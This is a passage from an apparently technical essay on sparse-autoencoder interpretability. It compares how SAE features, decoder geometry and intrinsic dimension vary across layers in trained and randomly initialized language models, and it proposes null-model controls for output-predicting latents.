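Random guessing would score 0.5 at detecting a concept. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without affecting others. Automatic interpretability scores were also close, at 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one.

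Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that the random baselines "match" ordinary SAEs. No single baseline comes close to ordinary SAEs on all the tests, and the headline comparison uses different baselines for different tests. Across three layers, ordinary SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for detecting concepts and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

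The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A vector of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of length 0.6 in a learned direction, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. A component that large leaves a lot of room for learning in a space with 2,304 dimensions, where unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular.

The study doesn't test the division by depth. It covers layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, all between 45% and 75% of the way through their models, and it doesn't count feature types. Its language models are fully trained, so it can't show what learning adds to them.

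Some latents in the partly random SAEs had labels such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". This weakens the common argument that a layer must contain abstract features because its latents have convincing abstract labels. Frozen SAEs could be a useful null model for depth if researchers trained them on every layer. If token entropy rose just as much across layers with random encoder vectors, the rise would reflect how the residual stream as a whole changes, and would be little evidence about the particular latents that ordinary SAEs learn.

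### Other depth profiles that need training

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, provide a second comparison of trained and random networks across layers. They used public SAEs for SmolLM2-135M and for a randomly initialized copy, trained with the same recipe on the same data at the same ten layers. They measured how evenly the decoder vectors share the available space. For $F$ latents in $d$ dimensions, the measure is

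$$R = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_i\,(1/h_i - 1)}{F/d - 1}$$

Here the leverage $h_i$ is 1 for a latent whose direction no combination of the others can reproduce, and smaller for latents in crowded directions. Suppose four latents share two dimensions. If two lie along each axis, every $h_i$ is 1/2 and $R$ is 1, its minimum. If three lie along one axis and one along the other, $h_i$ is 1/3 for each of the three and 1 for the fourth, and $R$ rises to 1.5.

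In the random copy, $R$ was nearly flat across depth, staying between 1.0038 and 1.0065. In the trained model, it was higher at all ten layers and varied much more, from 1.0105 at layer 3 to 1.0319 at the deepest layer tested. The recipe therefore doesn't create this depth profile on its own.

But $R$ doesn't measure feature types, and how it changes across layers differs between model families. In the Qwen models, it was highest in the middle layers and lowest at the deepest layer tested. SmolLM2 is also the only model for which Borobia and colleagues had a random copy.

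Measurements made without an SAE also suggest that a middle region is learned. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) estimated intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which the vectors vary locally. They used 20-token passages and five models with about 7 billion parameters and 32 layers each. The dimension peaked between about layers 6 and 20 in most of the models, but later in OPT, at layers 17 to 23.

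The peak was absent in untrained models and grew as Pythia trained. It also mostly disappeared when the researchers shuffled the words in the text. This control keeps the trained network and the word frequencies but destroys the sentences, so the peak depends on learned processing of connected text. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) found the middle peak again in trained models, and a second, late peak in some of them.

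At the main peak in intrinsic dimension, passages close together in the model's space had usually not been close at the first layer. This fits the idea that the middle layers depend less on surface form. But intrinsic dimension is an indirect sign of abstraction, as the conflicting interpretations of its peaks and dips show.

### What the architecture dictates

The architecture guarantees token-level features at layer 0 of any network, trained or not, because attention hasn't yet brought in context. Context is available in later layers, but the random versions of Pythia show that latents there don't necessarily depend on it.

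At the output end, every transformer multiplies its last vector by the output matrix to get a score for each possible next token. The last layer therefore affects the output even in a random network, where the scores are useless as predictions. So late layers hold information about the next token because of training, even though the architecture determines where that information has to end up.

Methods that compare decoder vectors with the output matrix can blur this distinction. In a random network with tied embeddings, a "vegetables" latent could promote its own word, as the "York" latent does in Gemma. These methods would then classify it as output-predicting, even though the network has not learned to predict anything.

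### An untested control for late layers

No one appears to have published how output-predicting latents are distributed across layers in trained and random versions of the same model. Researchers could start with the SmolLM2 SAEs that Borobia and colleagues used. For each latent, they could find the token that its decoder vector promotes most, then check how often that token comes next in the text where the latent fires. Geva and colleagues did a similar check for neurons, but used only the example that activated each neuron most.

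If "the" makes up 5% of the text, a latent that promotes "the" will be right about 5% of the time even if it fires at random. To correct for this, the researchers could subtract the match rate they get after shuffling the next tokens among the examples. They should also exclude cases where the next token repeats the current one, because the "vegetables" latent could match the next token only because the passage repeats the word.

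The comparison would be more informative with three null models:

- **All weights random:** matches above the shuffled rate would come from the text or the method.
- **Random layers with trained embeddings:** "Barack" might still promote "Obama", because the direct path from embedding to output can store common word pairs. Matches here would show how much prediction is possible without any learned layers.
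- **Only the last quarter of the layers random:** the features from earlier layers would remain in the residual stream. If the match rate rises near the output in the trained model but not in this one, the rise depends on what the late layers have learned.

If the match rate rose as much in the first two networks as in the trained model, the late part of the division would be an artifact of the measure. If it rose only in the trained model, that would be evidence that training produces a type of feature that predicts the model's output. The match rates at each layer would then show whether the rise begins gradually or at a boundary.
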